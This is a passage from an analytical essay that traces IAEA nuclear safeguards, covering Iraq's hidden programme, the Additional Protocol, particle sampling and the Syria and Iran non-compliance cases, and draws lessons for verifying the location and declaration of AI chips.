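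Accounts sometimes reveal a hidden activity, if it takes material from a declared store or leaves waste that doesn't match the state's declaration, as in North Korea. A state can avoid that risk by giving the hidden programme its own raw material, buildings and equipment, as Iraq did in the 1980s.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq was an early member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), who had led one of the later inspection teams, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

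In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and the related factories, and told the IAEA to inspect immediately. Iraq replied that it had none of the material, then admitted nine days later to having some.

The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the material that had been under safeguards. Iraqi staff had moved used reactor fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where. But at Tuwaitha itself, someone had stripped the bombed buildings of equipment, wrecked some of them further, and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had been there.

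The team also visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers. The inspectors noticed that the site had a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which didn't fit that explanation. Information then surfaced that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in its wartime bomb programme and later abandoned. Experts who had worked on the American machines studied the inspectors' photographs, and the site's purpose became much clearer.

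Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. The discs were calutron magnets. A second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, where guards refused to let the inspectors in. During the argument at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

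On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and some work on separating plutonium. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, about 40 significant quantities. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's own phosphate fertiliser industry. According to an assessment on exportcontrols.info, whose author took part in the inspections, the enrichment programme could have been expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. Iraq's declared accounts could balance without the 400 tonnes because it had never been entered in them.

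### Why inspectors had missed it

The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, reported or not. When governments negotiated the standard text for such agreements, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a state had reported. In practice, the agency spent the next twenty years checking declared material at declared facilities. It evaluated each facility separately and looked for secret production there, especially at research reactors, but it didn't search the rest of the country.

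Baute (2004), who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, attributes this in *Timeline Iraq* to a belief among governments that states which had promised not to build nuclear weapons would keep their word. Baute adds that the agency had not put together the many open sources on Iraq that existed in the late 1980s. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) describes a feeling at the agency that this was simply how inspectors did things. Iraq had built its parallel programme close to the installations inspectors were visiting.

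Baker lists Iran, Libya and Syria as countries that also built secret nuclear facilities under comprehensive safeguards agreements without those safeguards alerting the IAEA. But Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these agreements. Iraq came closest. After invading Kuwait, it planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but it dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

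This record suggests that checks at declared facilities deter cheating there. It may also mean that secret facilities were so easy to build that few states had to consider cheating at declared ones.

### The Additional Protocol

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Some of its measures needed no new legal authority, most importantly evaluating each state's nuclear programme as a whole. Others needed a new agreement, so in May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Each state decides whether to conclude a protocol based on it.

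| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also other buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines and mills, related research, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and closed facilities |
| Where inspectors can go | Mainly agreed points in declared facilities | Also the additional declared places and, to take environmental samples, other locations the agency specifies |
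| If they want to go further | Special inspection, which is very rare | Complementary access, normally with 24 hours' notice |

Complementary access is the agency's right to visit places outside the routine inspections. Inspectors already visiting a nuclear site can get access to another building there with as little as two hours' notice. The agency may not use this right "mechanistically or systematically" to check everything a state has declared under the protocol. If a state can't provide access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, such as at a neighbouring location.

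A comprehensive agreement already allows special inspections at undeclared places, but governments regard them as close to an accusation. Baker notes that the agency did not conduct one in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news reports described as a possible reactor. Complementary access lets inspectors ask to see a building without first arguing that the state has cheated.

Baute argues that with these powers, inspectors could have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, since Iraq would have had to declare every building on the site and let inspectors in. But Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere. Tarmiya was a separate site, and inspectors would have needed a reason to go there.

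### One particle on a cloth

Environmental sampling is the main technical reason a short visit can be so informative. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth, seals it in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. Enrichment plants process uranium as a gas, and a little escapes when staff connect or disconnect equipment. The gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles, which settle on floors, pipes and ledges.

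The laboratory searches the cloth for these particles and measures the uranium isotopes in each one it analyses. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. About 90 million of them would be uranium-235 if the uranium were natural, and almost 8 billion if it were enriched to 60%.

By measuring particles one at a time, the laboratory can detect enrichment that an average could hide. Suppose a cloth picks up 1,000 particles of equal size, 999 of natural uranium and one enriched to 60%. The average enrichment would be 0.78%, compared with 0.72% for natural uranium, and an analyst might overlook the difference. If the laboratory measures each particle separately, the enriched one is unmistakable. If the state has declared that its plant never enriched uranium above 5%, it has to explain where that particle came from.

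The particles may have an innocent explanation, because they can arrive on second-hand equipment or people's clothes. Inspectors also can't tell from a particle how much uranium the plant enriched. But removing every trace from a building is very hard, and Baute calls particle analysis one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification.

Satellite images and trade records are more useful for choosing where to take samples than as a substitute for sampling. Between 1998 and 2002, when it had no inspectors working in Iraq, the IAEA used commercial satellite images, but Baute found them far from sufficient to establish whether nuclear work was going on. From May 2002 the agency also reviewed every contract to export goods to Iraq. It learned a lot about how Iraq might buy equipment, but not enough to know what was happening inside the country.

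### Who tells inspectors where to look

In December 1991 Blix told the IAEA's board that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly. If a state hides something, inspectors need information about where to look. He wanted the agency to consider information from any source, including intelligence services, but to examine it critically because the source might have its own motives.

Baker found four states where the IAEA had investigated places that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Western agencies told the IAEA about the Syrian reactor and three other suspected sites only after Israel had bombed the reactor. Baker treats Iraq, the fourth state, separately because the Security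 Council had given inspectors exceptional powers there.

Four states are a very small sample, and almost all the evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force. The sample also can't include facilities that nobody has found. Baker notes that protocols have since helped the agency identify past undeclared research in South Korea and Egypt, though on a small scale.

Counting tips also understates what the inspectors contributed. In North Korea, laboratory results contradicted the declaration before satellite photographs suggested where to look. In Iraq, inspectors noticed the electricity supply at Tarmiya on their first visit. But Thorne's account shows how much they relied on intelligence, including for the search that found Iraq's weapon design documents in two buildings in central Baghdad.

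Tips can also be badly wrong. In 2002 several governments believed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, partly because of reports from defectors. Inspectors returned that November, and by 7 March 2003 they had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites without finding evidence of resumed nuclear activities. The American-led survey after the invasion did not contradict this finding. Baute suggests that inspectors could easily have resolved many of the concerns if they had been in Iraq all along.

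This helps explain why an intelligence agency that already knows about a secret site might want the IAEA to visit it. Other governments may not believe the intelligence agency, which can't reveal its sources and works for one country. Baker suggests those governments are more likely to accept the same finding from international inspectors.

### The broader conclusion

The IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion if it finds no sign that a state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. This is the agency's highest assurance, and it covers all nuclear material in the state, declared or not.

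According to the EEAS statement, 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2025 and 63 were still under evaluation. The number under evaluation has barely changed for years. Baker puts it at 60 for 2021 and 62 for the year before the pandemic. Individual states do still receive the broader conclusion. Morocco first received it for 2024, according to the IAEA.

A state without an Additional Protocol can't receive the broader conclusion. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force in June 2025. The agency still looks for signs of undeclared activity in states that have only a comprehensive agreement, but its policy is not to report that such activity is absent, because it has too few ways to check.

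The broader conclusion means the agency looked for signs of hidden activity and found none. Baker describes the protocols as almost untested, because no state is known to have built or operated a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while a protocol was in force. The protocols may deter states from trying, or the states most likely to try may have avoided them.

### Chips leave no dust

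Baker finds no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling for AI. If a company runs 1,000 chips in a warehouse for a year and then removes them, dust wiped from the floor will not show that they were there. Electricity bills and network records may exist, but an inspector would have to know which warehouse to ask about.

Signed replies don't fill this gap, because an unregistered or disabled chip doesn't send any.

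One large advantage of chips over uranium is that so few factories can make them. Uranium ore exists in many countries, and Iraq extracted some of its uranium while making fertiliser. Nobody makes advanced AI chips as a by-product. A verifier could count the chips as they leave the factories and compare the total with what owners later declare.

### A balance for the whole world

Suppose every maker of one chip model reports its production, and every holder in the world files a declaration:

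| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Finished and tested since the model was launched | 2,000,000 |
| Declared by owners, in service or spare | 1,850,000 |
| Declared by distributors and server makers, or in transit | 90,000 |
| Destroyed, with the remains checked | 20,000 |
| **Not in any declaration** | **40,000** |

The last figure is the first minus the other three. It is equivalent to MUF, with the whole world as a single material balance area. No regulator has drawn up such a balance. If one did, it could match identifiers to list the 40,000 chips individually. The makers' sales records would show who first bought each one. If 25,000 of them had gone to the same distributor, investigators could start there without waiting for a tip.

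A false declaration would still hide an undeclared chip. If 5,000 of the declared chips were dummies, the balance would show 40,000 chips in unknown hands when the true number was 45,000. The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment would have left no gap in a balance based on serial numbers. The global balance therefore depends on physical checks at declared sites to confirm that the declarations are correct.

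It also depends on the production figure. Chips are cut from round silicon wafers, and many are faulty. Suppose a factory processes 40,000 wafers with room for 60 chips on each, or 2.4 million chips in all, and reports that 83.3% work. That gives the 2 million in the table. If 85% really work, the factory has made another 40,000 good chips without declaring them, as many as the whole gap. The verifier would need to account for the rejected chips too, just as nuclear inspectors must account for waste.

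Purchases provide another check. If each chip needs five stacks of high-speed memory, 2 million chips need 10 million stacks. A factory that bought 10.2 million would have to show what happened to the other 200,000, enough for 40,000 chips. Only a few companies make this memory, so the verifier could get the figures directly from them.

Baker suggests monitoring these purchases, fitting instruments to the production machines and stationing inspectors around the factory. The last idea comes from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept about 30 monitors living beside the other's missile plants to check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. This kind of monitoring would work less well for chips, because someone could carry several out in a briefcase. The two countries' later treaty, New START, dropped these permanent posts, reportedly because they were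 expensive and not very useful.

A secret chip factory would be harder to hide than a few cases of chips. It would need specialised machines and materials from a small number of suppliers, and Baker proposes monitoring those suppliers' sales and checking satellite images. But the balance would be global only if every country with AI chip factories took part. Chinese companies also make AI chips, so a count that covered only the factories supplying American designers would omit part of the world's production.

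### How many chips are already missing

The best available figure for smuggling is Epoch AI's total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, the sum of alleged cases. It leaves out smuggling that nobody has noticed but includes allegations that may be false, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

A global balance could provide an independent estimate of the same quantity, but not with the data available now. If each of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate counted as one H100, the alleged smuggling would be about 1.5% of the world's stock. A 5% error in the stock estimate would be about a million chips, more than three times the number analysts were trying to find. The same problem arises at the reprocessing plant, where the loss is small compared with the uncertainty in the total.

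Serial numbers would remove most of this uncertainty for newly made chips. For older chips, the verifier would depend on past sales records, and some owners would have lost track of their equipment or gone out of business. Many chips would therefore probably be unaccounted for in the first balance for ordinary reasons, and separating them from smuggled chips might take years.

In the meantime, regulators will mostly depend on tips, as the IAEA has. Grunewald and Fist recommended a whistleblower programme for chip exports alongside their proposed notification rule. An employee who has seen servers being relabelled can give a regulator an address, which neither a case count nor a balance provides.

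### Looking for the buildings

Chips in use also consume electricity, and almost all of it turns into heat. An electricity company or a satellite may therefore be able to detect a hidden data centre. Baker notes that analysts looking for secret nuclear plants can use infrared images, or look for roofs where snow doesn't settle in winter. Satellite images can also show construction, cooling equipment and new power lines.

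*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection and says infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The paper notes that no published study has measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

That missing number is very important because hidden data centres would be rare. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings with a large electricity supply, and two of them are undeclared AI data centres. A test that detects 95% of such centres and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would probably flag both, along with about 100 factories, cold stores and ordinary data centres, and someone would have to investigate them all to find the two.

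Software can do better with data from inside the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use, network traffic and how hard the chips were working. The operators of a secret site wouldn't supply such data, and nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when someone deliberately disguises the training.

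Smaller loads are also harder to detect. The H100s needed to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month would draw about 4 megawatts, but a company willing to take a year would need only about a third of a megawatt. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts. A satellite would have little chance of picking out a load that small in an industrial district.

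The electricity supply at Tarmiya was revealing because Iraq had claimed that the site made transformers. A verifier looking for undeclared chips could also compare a site's power supply with its stated purpose. A 4-megawatt connection needs explaining at a warehouse that is said to store furniture, but not at a steelworks. Even if the owner never filed a chip declaration, the stated purpose could come from planning applications, tax filings or electricity contracts.

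The easiest place to hide chips may be a declared data centre, where high power use and heat are expected. If a company adds 200 undeclared chips to a hall of 20,000, the hall's electricity use rises by about 1%, which a warm week could also cause. To detect this kind of concealment, Baker proposes that inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, compare the building with its floor plans and watch the exits in case someone moves equipment ahead of them. They would also need access to the rooms that supposedly contain no chips, just as the inspectors at Tuwaitha needed to see the other three-quarters of the site.

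## From a discrepancy to a finding of non-compliance

If an inspector finds 200 chips in a supposedly empty server room, someone may have hidden them or filled in a form incorrectly. The IAEA goes through several steps between noticing a mismatch and accusing a state, and different people decide at each step. The secretariat, the agency's permanent staff under the director general, makes the technical decisions. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether to accuse the state.

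| Step | What it means | Who decides | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Two pieces of information about the state disagree | Inspectors and evaluators | Explain |
| Discrepancy | The disagreement involves the operator's records, the state's reports, or what inspectors and their devices observed | Inspectors | Correct the report or explain |
| Anomaly | An unusual condition might result from diversion or misuse, or a problem stops the agency from drawing a conclusion | Secretariat | Explain, or give access |
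| No conclusion | The agency lacks the evidence to say that material stayed in peaceful use | Secretariat, reporting to the board | Supply the missing reports and access |
| Non-compliance | The state has violated its safeguards agreement | Board of Governors, usually by vote | Argue its case, then remedy the breach |
| Sanctions or other measures | Other states put pressure on the violator | UN Security Council | Negotiate or comply |

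The IAEA glossary defines most of these terms, though it uses "inconsistency" only as an ordinary word. Its one-line definition of non-compliance sets no threshold for how serious a violation must be, so the board has to judge that in each case.

Most discrepancies never lead to a finding of non-compliance. After an inspection, the IAEA usually has 60 days to tell the state what it found and whether the state has resolved it. Resolving one discrepancy can expose another, as happened in Iran. In March 2022 inspectors checked uranium that Iran had moved from a Tehran laboratory to a conversion plant, and the amount did not match Iran's declaration. According to the IAEA, Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024, which settled the matter at the plant. But the corrected figures meant that the laboratory had sent less uranium than Iran had declared twenty years earlier. In May 2024 the agency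 told Iran that some uranium from experiments in the 1990s was unaccounted for, and that measurement error could not explain the gap. Iran then said the plant's accounts should be revised again, but the agency refused to reopen them.

### Refusals and withheld conclusions

If a state refuses inspectors access to a place they have a right to see, the refusal is a possible anomaly, even if they have found nothing else wrong. Otherwise a state with something to hide could keep a clean record by refusing every awkward request. A refusal doesn't prove guilt, because the state may be protecting a military secret or fear an attack, but inspectors can treat it as a problem without first showing what is at the site.

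The agency can also withhold a conclusion without accusing anyone, as it did for material in Ukraine that it could not reach. It may warn the state first. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran that without reports on the bombed facilities, and access to check them, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had diverted no material.

Under the standard agreement, the board may report a state to the Security Council without showing that the state diverted any material. The board only has to find that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion.

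### Why special inspections are rare

A special inspection either adds to the routine visits or gives inspectors access to more places or information than a routine inspection does. The agency can ask for one to check a state's special report, such as a report of lost material. It can also ask for one when it considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency to do its job.

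The state and the agency must consult at once, but inspectors get extra access only with the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the board can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay. If the state still refuses, it risks a finding of non-compliance.

Only two cases involving special inspections are well known. Romania invited the agency in 1992, after the fall of its communist government, to look into work done under the old regime. In 1993, North Korea refused a request for a special inspection, which led to a finding of non-compliance within two months. A director general who asks for one therefore has to be ready for a confrontation and expect the board's support. If a state has an Additional Protocol, complementary access is usually easier.

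### South Korea, Syria and Iran

| | South Korea | Syria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared activity | Experiments between 1982 and 2000 | Reactor under construction until 2007 | Work with uranium, mostly 1995–2003 |
| Disclosure or first visit | August 2004 | June 2008 | February 2019 |
| Board's decision | November 2004 | June 2011 | June 2025 |
| Time between them | 3 months | 3 years | 6 years 4 months |
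| Outcome | "Serious concern", no finding | Non-compliance | Non-compliance |

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004 and required it to declare much more about its nuclear research. That August, the government told the agency that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 g of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists had separated about 0.7 g of plutonium in 1982.

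The board called the failure to report this work a serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that South Korea had cooperated, and that there was no sign of the experiments continuing. The leniency is easy to understand, since the plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. But South Korea had used nuclear material without making the report its agreement required, which fits the glossary's definition of non-compliance.

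Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007, and inspectors visited the following June. Syria said the building had not been nuclear but produced no documents to support this. In its resolution (IAEA, 2011), the board complained that since that visit Syria had refused to discuss the site substantively or to give access to other places. The United States urged Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, to request a special inspection, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011) he did not. By then the site offered less evidence than it once had, and if Syria had refused an inspection, the board would have had to choose between confronting Syria and backing down.

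Amano took a slower route, and in May 2011 the agency concluded that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. On 9 June the board voted 17 to 6 to find Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare the reactor and provide its design. The board did not have to establish whether Syria wanted the reactor for a bomb. Some governments disputed the grounds for referring the case to the Security Council, which was never likely to act because Russia and China were opposed.

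After Syrians overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024, the new government took inspectors to the relevant sites, and in August 2026 they excavated the bombed one. Zappei (2026), in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, reports that Grossi described a nearly complete reactor that could have produced material for weapons. The EEAS also lists a plant that had made the reactor's fuel and a place where Syria had stored it. Confirming the agency's assessment had taken 15 years and a change of government. The board ended the case by consensus on 9 September 2026.

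### Six years of questions to Iran

In 2018 Israel stole a large archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work and shared it with the IAEA. The agency drew up questions about four places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. They did not return to the fourth, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, because a visit would have had no value after Iran levelled the site in 2003 and 2004.

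The agency stopped asking about two of the four sites without accepting that Iran had been entitled to keep them secret. It concluded that scientists at Lavisan-Shian had drilled and processed a disc of uranium metal, and in January 2022 told Iran that the issue was "no longer outstanding", because further questions were unlikely to achieve anything. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, stress that "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved". The agency closed its questions about the second site, Marivan, in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, Iran attributed the uranium there to a mine and laboratory that another country had run, and the agency called this a possible explanation.

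That left Varamin, which the agency considered a small uranium-processing plant, and Turquzabad, a warehouse where it believed Iran had kept contaminated equipment or nuclear material until 2018. The board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 asking Iran to cooperate. From November 2022 it called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent", the strongest language in the standard agreement, but it did not press for a special inspection.

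Iran answered many of the questions, but not to the agency's satisfaction. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical, and that saboteurs had probably contaminated both places. It also objected that the agency was relying on forged documents from Israel, and that in 2015 the board had closed questions about Iran's past work.

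Iran's objection to the documents has some merit where the agency describes what scientists were trying to build, because much of that evidence came from the archive. The objection is much weaker for the uranium, since inspectors collected the particles themselves. Sabotage at a warehouse also wouldn't explain why uranium was missing from the laboratory's accounts. The 2015 decision ended an inquiry into weapons work, whereas the later inquiry concerned whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material.

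On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. In the same resolution, it separately found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites added a second dispute to the first. The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, more than seven and a half years after inspectors took the first samples.

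### Evidence or politics

The board ended Syria's case and reported Iran to the UN Security Council on the same day. Governments disagree about whether politics influences such decisions. Russia, China and Iran said the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States had defended an earlier resolution on Iran as "technical, apolitical" in its *U.S. Statement* (2025).

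The voting looks political. Russia and China opposed the finding against Syria in 2011, the finding against Iran in 2025 and the referral in 2026. The United States supported all three, while the board made no finding against South Korea, a US ally. The 2011 Carnegie Endowment commentary suggested that the board and the secretariat should define what counts as non-compliance, and warned that many non-aligned states no longer trusted the secretariat on verification.

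However, the excavation in Syria supports the secretariat's technical work, whatever the motives of the governments that voted on it. Quantity alone also does not explain why the board treated Iran more harshly than South Korea. Albright and colleagues put the undeclared uranium metal from the Tehran laboratory at about 10 kg, a thousandth of a significant quantity of natural uranium. The clearest difference is that South Korea admitted its experiments and helped inspectors investigate, while Iran and Assad's Syria denied theirs. Once the new Syrian government cooperated, it got its case closed with the support of both camps.

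Evidence probably determines which cases reach the board, and politics probably has a large influence on when the board acts and how severely. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a state was treated leniently because it cooperated or because it had powerful allies.

### Which chip mismatches call for a visit

No regulator has a similar set of steps for mismatches between an ownership record and a chip's signed replies. A scheme could start by sorting them according to how easily an honest company could have caused them:

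| Mismatch | Ordinary explanation | First response | When to send someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip misses a reply | Restart, network fault | Query it again automatically | It stays silent for a week and nobody has filed a repair note |
| The identifier is wrong by one character | Typing error | Ask for a correction, keeping the old entry visible | No chip with the corrected identifier replies |
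| Only the seller reports a sale | Late paperwork | Ask the buyer | The buyer denies having the chip |
| A reply is too slow to confirm the site | Poor connection | Time it again from a closer landmark | The chip keeps failing |
| A chip replies from close to a landmark abroad | Unreported move | Demand an explanation the same day | At once |
| A "scrapped" chip replies | Wrong chip recorded as scrapped | Ask where it is | At once, and check other scrapped chips |
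| The same key replies from two distant places | Very few | Disregard all replies signed with that key | At once, at both places |
| The holder refuses a visit | Trade secrets, security | Offer a restricted visit | The refusal itself goes to the regulator |

The first three are usually clerical errors. The fourth is ambiguous because a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. The next three are much stronger evidence, though an inspector still has to find out who made the false entry or copied the key.

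To handle refusals, the scheme could borrow what the Additional Protocol calls managed access. A state may ask inspectors to work in a way that protects commercial secrets, as long as they can still answer the question they came to settle. A data centre could cover its screens and hide its customers' names while an inspector checks ten circuit boards. If it still refused, the verifier would record a possible anomaly, as the IAEA does.

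The verifier could also withhold a conclusion about some of a company's chips. If 990 of 1,000 chips reply, it could report 990 as verified and ten as unverified without suggesting that anyone had smuggled the ten. But this status needs a time limit, or a dishonest company could leave its missing chips "unverified" for years.

### A thousand alarms a month

Even a very reliable check produces a lot of false alarms when it covers enough chips. Suppose that in any month, 0.1% of honestly declared chips fail to match their records because of some fault or clerical error. For a million chips:

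1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a month

That is 12,000 false alarms a year. If each required a one-day visit and an inspector could make 200 visits a year, the scheme would need 60 inspectors just to investigate innocent companies. The IAEA often accepts a false-alarm probability of about 1% when it tests nuclear accounts, but it runs far fewer tests. At 1%, a million chips would produce 10,000 false alarms a month.

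Suppose smugglers also take 50 chips that month, and every one sets off an alarm. Only 50 of the 1,050 alarms are real, so a regulator that accused each company at the first alarm would be wrong about 95% of the time.

Checks that take little effort can greatly improve these odds. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 false alarms disappear when the verifier queries the chips again over the following week, and companies' repair notes explain another 80. That leaves 20 false alarms and 50 real ones, so about 71% of the verifier's visits would uncover smuggling.

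A careful smuggler would file false repair notes for the 50 missing chips. They would then be among 130 alarms with an explanation on file, so the verifier should visit some of those too. If it picked six of the 130 at random, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one smuggled chip.

Inspectors can also look at how many alarms occur together. A company with 1,000 chips would expect about one false alarm a month. If faults were independent, the chance of ten or more in the same month would be about one in nine million. But a broken network switch can silence a whole rack, so ten alarms together justify phoning the data centre that day but don't justify accusing it.

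### Who would rule, and what could follow

The inspectors who establish the facts should not also decide the penalty. For export controls, the verifier could report what it found, the regulator could decide whether the company had broken the rules, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Publishing the standard of proof in advance would help, since the IAEA's board has had to decide for itself whether "very likely" was enough.

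The consequences could increase with the strength of the evidence. A company with a clerical mismatch would correct its record. A company that missed the deadline for explaining a silent chip would have to accept a visit, and if it refused, it could lose deliveries of new chips until it let the inspector in. The regulator can easily reverse this suspension if the company turns out to be innocent. Fines and the loss of export licences would follow a formal finding, and the American government can already impose both.

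Each step would need a much shorter deadline for AI chips than for nuclear material. The board made its finding on Iran six years and four months after the first samples there. In that time, 1,000 missing H100s running at full speed could complete about twenty training runs of 10^25 FLOP, one after another.

The last step, punishing a violator, would be harder under an agreement between governments. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish violators itself and depends on the Security Council and powerful states. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Council. The United States and China, the two countries that an agreement on AI chips would most need to bind, both have vetoes in the Council.

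The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept a veto from blocking the return of earlier UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They returned this way in 2025, though Russia and China disputed that the move was legal. A chip agreement could similarly stop deliveries automatically after an unresolved refusal, unless its members voted to continue them.

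## Legal authority, consent and cost

Penalties deter only governments that have joined an agreement. IAEA inspectors have no general right to enter a country. They can visit a nuclear plant because its government signed an agreement that lets them in, usually in return for something it wanted.

### Reactors in return for inspection

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The NPT made this exchange part of a treaty. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can. Article III requires safeguards in return and forbids members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards.

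In 1992 exporting countries tightened their terms through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their rules, by making comprehensive safeguards a condition of major new sales. A country that wanted to import one reactor then generally had to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. The United Arab Emirates went further in a 2009 agreement with the United States, giving up enrichment and reprocessing on its own soil. It bought its four reactors at Barakah from South Korea.

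A safeguards agreement legally requires a government to make declarations, but the government can still withdraw its consent. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice, a right North Korea invoked in 1993.

### The five exempt states

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and might expose industrial secrets, while American and British competitors would be exempt. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. These promises led to the voluntary offer agreements.

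The nuclear-weapon states' offers to accept inspections addressed the commercial complaint more than the political one. Inspectors at an American power station can't reveal a forbidden weapons programme, because the treaty allows the United States to have weapons. In exchange, the five nuclear-weapon states promised in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other members think they have broken that promise. Brazil has long declined to conclude an Additional Protocol, partly because of the lack of disarmament, and Egypt has declined partly because Israel remains outside the NPT.

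### Inspection without espionage

The standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to protect any commercial and industrial secrets it learns. A state that does not want to send especially sensitive design information to Vienna can ask the agency to study it on the state's premises. A state can also object to individual inspectors, which protects secrets but can weaken inspections. Iran used this power in September 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists.

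The Additional Protocol allows managed access, in which a state may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route. The state may do this to keep information useful to weapon-makers from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The protocol also requires the agency to run a strict confidentiality system, which the board reviews periodically.

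In 2004, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. After months of negotiation, the IAEA agreed that inspectors could check the pipework and the uranium going in and out without seeing the centrifuges. This worked because the inspectors needed to know how much uranium the plant had enriched, and they could find that out without learning how the centrifuges were built.

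### Five premises

The case for applying the same model to AI chips rests on five premises:

1. There is a danger that the parties all want to detect.
2. The holders of chips gain something by accepting checks.
3. Inspectors can do their work without exposing secrets.
4. The cost is bearable.
5. It is worth knowing where a chip is, even though its location doesn't reveal what it computes.

People who debate an "IAEA for AI" often have different institutions in mind. Some want a body to set safety standards for AI models, and others want one to count chips. An objection to the first may apply only weakly to the second.

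### A danger everyone wants to detect

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the founding of the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023 (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). Objections came within weeks. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, argued against the IAEA model in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, called nuclear technology and AI "very different types of technology".

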